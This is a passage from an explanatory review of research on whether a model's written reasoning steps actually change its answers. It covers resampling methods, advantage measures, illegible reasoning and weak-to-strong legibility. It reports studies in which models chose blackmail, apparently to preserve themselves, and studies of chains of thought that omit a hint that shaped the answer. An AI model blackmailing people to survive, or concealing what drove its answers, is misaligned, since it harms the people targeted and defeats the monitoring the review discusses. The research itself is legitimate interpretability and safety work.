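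The recorded games would allow a related check on the written plans. In some of them, the opponent must have played a reply that the model had anticipated in its trace, along with the move it would play next. If the model then plays that move more often than a similar model that never wrote it down, the deeper search helps predict its later play, even if it had little effect on the earlier move. But since the models receive only the current board each turn, a match would more likely mean that the model had found the same move again than that it had followed its earlier plan.

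## Finding which written steps change the answer

Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from four-in-a-row traces, which left the models with text they might never have written. A researcher can instead stop an unedited trace at some point and have the model write the rest many times. If the model usually reaches a certain answer when it continues from just after a step, but only sometimes when it continues from just before it, the step made that answer more likely.

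Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use this method to find out which steps matter and whether a reader can identify them from the text. In one competition geometry problem, the model writes at step 220, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again." At step 305, it writes that there may be an error "in the coordinate assignment for point A". The first check did not change the probability that the model would reach its final answer, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%.

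### The value of an unfinished solution

The definitions come from reinforcement learning. A state s is the prompt plus all the steps written so far, and a is the next step. The reward r is 1 if the finished solution ends in a particular answer and 0 if it doesn't. The value of a state, the Q-value of a step and the advantage of a step are then

V(s) = P(r = 1 | s)

Q(s, a) = P(r = 1 | s, a)

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

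For the second self-check, V is about 0.52 and Q is about 0.94, so the advantage is about 0.42. Writing a step puts the model in a new state, so the Q-value of a step is the value of the next state.

Du and colleagues mostly set the reward to 1 when a continuation ends in the same answer as the original trace, whether or not that answer is right. They call the resulting advantage self-advantage. A step that introduces a fatal mistake can have a negative advantage towards the right answer but a positive self-advantage, because it makes the trace's eventual wrong answer more likely.

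They estimate each value by sampling 50 continuations. If 26 of the 50 sampled before a step match the original answer and 47 of the 50 sampled after it do, the estimated advantage is 0.42. Chance is very unlikely to produce a difference that large. Smaller differences are harder to distinguish from chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.1 when both probabilities are near one half. Detecting a true change of 0.1 between two neighbouring points would take about 392 continuations at each, and some traces have hundreds of steps.

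The researchers therefore assume that the value stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps. This lets them pool the continuations within a stretch, so a stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 continuations. An algorithm divides the trace into the level stretches that best fit the counts, with a penalty for each extra division. A step at a division is "consequential" if there is at least a 95% probability that the value jumps by more than 0.1 in either direction, and if the data are sufficient to attribute the jump to that step rather than to a group of neighbours.

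When the continuations were split into two halves, 97% to 99% of the consequential steps found in one half replicated in the other, compared with 10% to 36% for ordinary step-by-step tests. The method is weaker when the value climbs gradually. In simulations where the value climbed steadily over five steps, the method still identified a single step 81% of the time. About 13% of the long traces showed signs of such a climb.

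### Few steps matter, and thinking mode raises the starting value

The data consist of ten solutions to each of 180 mathematics problems, written by Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before they answer. Sampling from so many steps takes a lot of compute, so Du and colleagues used thinking mode only with the 1.7B model and on three of the six problem sets. They also left out traces of more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total.

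Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of the 1.7B model's steps without thinking mode and about 0.5% with it. Without thinking mode, solutions to the hardest problems almost always contained at least one, while solutions to easy problems often had none. In correct solutions, the steps that most often mattered were expressions of doubt and self-checks. In wrong solutions, it was the statement of the final answer, which suggests that the model often made up an answer at the end.

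The researchers call the probability of a right answer high if it is confidently above 50%, which takes at least 32 successes in 50 continuations. The share of solutions in which this probability was high from the first step to the last rose from 24% to 61% with thinking mode. Without thinking mode, the share rose from 25% to 39% between the smallest and the largest model. They conclude that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

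That conclusion goes too far, because the value at the first step is the probability that the model will be right after it has written all its reasoning. A model that reliably counts digits would start with a high value on Parity, yet Xu and colleagues couldn't read the answer from the hidden states until the counting was nearly done. A high starting value shows that the model can reliably solve the problem, but not that it has already done so. Leaving out the longest traces may also have raised the 61%, if the model tends to write more on problems it fails.

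### Necessary steps with no advantage

Suppose a model has to evaluate a long logical expression and is good enough to succeed from any point in its solution. Du and colleagues note that a step that evaluates one part is then logically necessary but has zero advantage, because the model would have written it anyway. They derive how advantage relates to a comparison with the model's other options:

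A_other(s, a) = A(s, a) / (1 − π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model writes step a in state s, and A_other is the step's gain over the average alternative. Suppose a model writes a certain step 90% of the time, and succeeds 95% of the time after that step but 15% of the time after any other. The value before the step is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.87, so the step's advantage is 0.95 − 0.87 = 0.08, which is too small to count as consequential. Its gain over the alternatives, A_other, is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80.

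They did not measure this second quantity, because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps are the same. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had already tried something similar. They took 20 solutions to ten hard mathematics problems by a 14B reasoning model and sampled 100 continuations at every sentence. To score a sentence, they kept only the continuations in which a sentence with a different meaning had taken its place. They then measured how far the final answers without the original sentence (p) differed from those with it (q):

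importance = Σ p(x) · log [p(x) / q(x)]

The sum runs over all final answers x. This measure doesn't show whether a sentence makes the right answer more or less likely. For example, a sentence might leave the right answer at 50% but change the shares of two wrong answers from 40% and 10% to 10% and 40%. Its importance would be 0.42, although its advantage towards the right answer would be zero. The measure also becomes unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same sentence, because few of the 100 continuations then contain an alternative.

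One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's first approach gives 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the first digit needs only three, and the right answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model switches to a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. From that point on, far more of the continuations reach the answer 19.

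Forcing an answer right after sentence 13, as Datta and colleagues did, would miss this effect because the decision doesn't yet contain the result. Across all 20 solutions, forced answers made calculations look most important, while resampling gave more weight to sentences that state a plan or express doubt. Some attention heads also focused on these kinds of sentences, but the attention a sentence received correlated only weakly (0.22) with its measured effect on later sentences.

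Du and colleagues agree about doubt, but they also found that in thinking mode, calculations in correct solutions often affected the answer. This may be partly because they score blocks of text separated by blank lines, and one block can contain both a decision and the calculation that follows.

### Reasons that return after removal

Removing an idea once also has little effect if the model writes it again a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample until the idea no longer reappears, and call the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. They study a scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves.

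Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would probably take for the motive, disappeared after one to four attempts. Their complete absence hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Statements of a plan had a larger effect, but the method partly guarantees this, because a trace that never contains anything like a plan for blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever made the model take another course. Selecting traces without such sentences could also exaggerate the effect of the survival sentences, so the finding that they had almost none is more convincing than the result for plans.

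Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences of doubt or ethical concern to discourage blackmail. Sentences the model had produced at that point changed the outcome much more than handwritten ones with a similar meaning. So when any test replaces a written step by hand and the edit has little effect, the model may simply have ignored text that didn't fit its reasoning.

### Clear reasoning that leaves out the cause

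A chain of thought can be legible without being faithful. Macar and colleagues told a model that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer, then selected 40 chains of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the professor. They copied longer and longer portions of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The share of continuations that ended in the wrong answer mostly rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices, including how often the model reconsidered. The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

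In a similar test, Du and colleagues gave the 1.7B model, in thinking mode, 100 anecdotes and asked whether the writer of each was in the wrong. When the prompt mentioned an expert who thought the writer wasn't, the model's agreement with that view rose from 37% to 95%, and the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%.

The two results are compatible. The expert's opinion stayed in the prompt, so every continuation could use it, and the answer was nearly certain before the first step. Macar and colleagues removed the hint and measured how much of its influence remained through the text alone.

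A sentence that openly cites the professor would be faithful on this point, but it could have no advantage if the answer was already certain. The chains that never mention the professor are easy to read but leave out what influenced the answer.

### Can a reader pick out the steps that matter?

Du and colleagues asked four language models of up to 32 billion parameters to estimate each step's advantage, giving them the problem, the right answer and the full solution. They scored the resulting rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the consequential steps come near the top. A random ranking scores about 0.02, the share of steps that are consequential.

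The labels come from a limited number of samples, so a perfect score isn't possible. To find a realistic ceiling, the researchers used half of the continuations to rank the steps and the other half to label them, which gave a score of about 0.6. The best judge model scored 0.065 on the main problem sets and 0.080 on another set, which is better than chance but far below the ceiling.

They then trained models, which they call critics, specifically for this task. On new problems from the main sets, the critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 for solutions with wrong answers but no more than 0.10 for solutions with right answers. Among the 0.5% of steps the critics ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions and 8% to 16% in right ones. Larger critics did barely better than small ones.

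Critics may do better on wrong solutions partly because the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to recognise. When the researchers instead measured advantage towards the right answer, scores were lower overall, and critics did at least as well on right solutions as on wrong ones, relative to chance.

A step's importance is hard to judge from the text because it depends on what the model would have done without that step. The check on point A mattered because the model failed to reach its final answer in about half of the continuations without it. A stronger model might find the sign error every time, and the same sentence would then have an advantage near zero. So even a reader who follows the geometry perfectly would need to know how reliable the model is. People who know a model well might do better than the judges here, but the study did not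 test human readers. It also covers only small models, and it tests judges and critics only on mathematics.

### Text that nobody can read

Some chains of thought are illegible. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, had a language model grade the legibility of 14 models' reasoning on graduate-level science questions. The open models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often lapsed into random words and foreign characters, then returned to coherent text for the final answer. The Claude models' reasoning was more legible.

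Jose then tested whether the unreadable text helps QwQ answer correctly. Accuracy fell by 53% when QwQ was forced to answer using only the reasoning before the text became unreadable. But when QwQ answered each question 100 times, the average correlation between legibility and correctness was close to zero (0.06). The first result seems to show that unreadable reasoning helps, and the second that it doesn't.

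The two results are consistent because they use different comparisons. The cutting experiment compares unreadable reasoning with no further reasoning, while the correlation compares it with more readable reasoning about the same question. If QwQ solved 60% of the questions with either kind of reasoning and 30% after the cut, we would see both results. Unreadable text would then be useful, but no more useful than readable text.

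The cut is also a crude test because it removes everything after the first unreadable passage. In the bamboo problem, a model might convert 20 feet to 240 inches, write a line of nonsense, and then do the subtraction and division correctly. Cutting at the nonsense would remove both calculations, so accuracy would fall even if the nonsense had no effect on the answer. Removing only the nonsense, or replacing it with random words of the same length, would be more informative.

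There is also a problem with the data. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran the R1 experiment with Jose's code but sent the questions to a different company that hosts the model:

| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Answers with a score of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

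The second host's version was easier to read and more accurate, so the original host had probably set the model up badly. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes the original host's text as "token soup", which looks almost like tokens picked at random from the vocabulary.

Jose accepted this in a comment and agreed that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. Jose thinks the results for QwQ may depend less on the host, but isn't confident. The 2025 figures are therefore poor evidence of how often reasoning models write unreadable text. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* notes that researchers have observed such text in OpenAI's models. It also describes the difficulty of reproducing this text in open models and detecting it with a judge model.

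### Reasoning that a weaker model can follow

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, test legibility without judges. They give a weak model the first part of a strong model's reasoning and let it finish the problem. The reasoning's transfer utility is the weak model's accuracy, averaged over beginnings of many lengths.

For example, a weak model might solve 20%, 50%, 80% and 100% of a set of problems after reading a quarter, half, three quarters and all of another model's reasoning, an average of 62.5%. If the reasoning leaves the crucial steps to the end, the figures might be 20%, 20%, 20% and 100%, an average of 40%. A second score measures how evenly the gains are spread, because reasoning that states the answer in its first line could otherwise score well.

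The study covers 84,396 traces from 12 open models, on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. The table shows six of the models, with their transfer rank out of 12:

| Model | Accuracy | Transfer rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

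Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer and say that the best-performing models rank lowest for transfer. The top model fits that description, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranks third for accuracy and first for transfer. The correlation is about −0.17 when calculated from only the overall ranks of the 12 models. Better models therefore have only a slight tendency to be less helpful to weak readers, with large exceptions.

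Transfer utility is more useful for predicting how well a weak model can check the reasoning. On mathematics problems, it correlated strongly (about 0.9) with how often a weak monitor was right when it flagged a trace as wrong. On science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. A weak model that can check a line of algebra may lack the knowledge to check a claim about chemistry. The researchers did not test whether making reasoning easier to follow would improve monitoring, or whether people find the same traces helpful.

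Transfer utility doesn't measure faithfulness either. If a model recalled a proof from memory but wrote it out as if discovering it, the proof could still guide a weaker model very well.

### What a reader can infer from one step

Suppose a solution to the base-16 problem contains the line "I'll convert the number to decimal first". A reader can check that the method is sound and that the later steps carry it out, but can't tell from the text whether the model would have reached 19 without the line. Finding that out requires sampling continuations from just before the line.

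If nearly all of those continuations also end in 19, the line has almost no advantage, but it may still state a plan. The model may reliably follow a plan to convert to decimal, whether or not it uses these words. Or it may sometimes convert and sometimes count the leading zeros, with equal success. A researcher can distinguish these cases by checking which method each continuation uses. If the prompt contains a hint, the researcher should also repeat the test without it, because the hint may have already fixed the answer.

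If the line were garbled, a reader couldn't check the method, but the line might still have helped. Advantage is just as easy to measure for unreadable text, because it depends only on the final answers. If the probability of 19 jumped after the garbled line, the researcher could replace the line with a plain instruction to convert to decimal. If the continuations then converted and succeeded just as often, that would suggest that the garbled line had the same effect as the instruction, though it wouldn't prove that the two had the same meaning.

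Someone who monitors a model for bad intentions should also read the steps that don't change its answer. If a model chose blackmail in every continuation from the start, none of its steps would change the answer, even if they plainly stated its plan.
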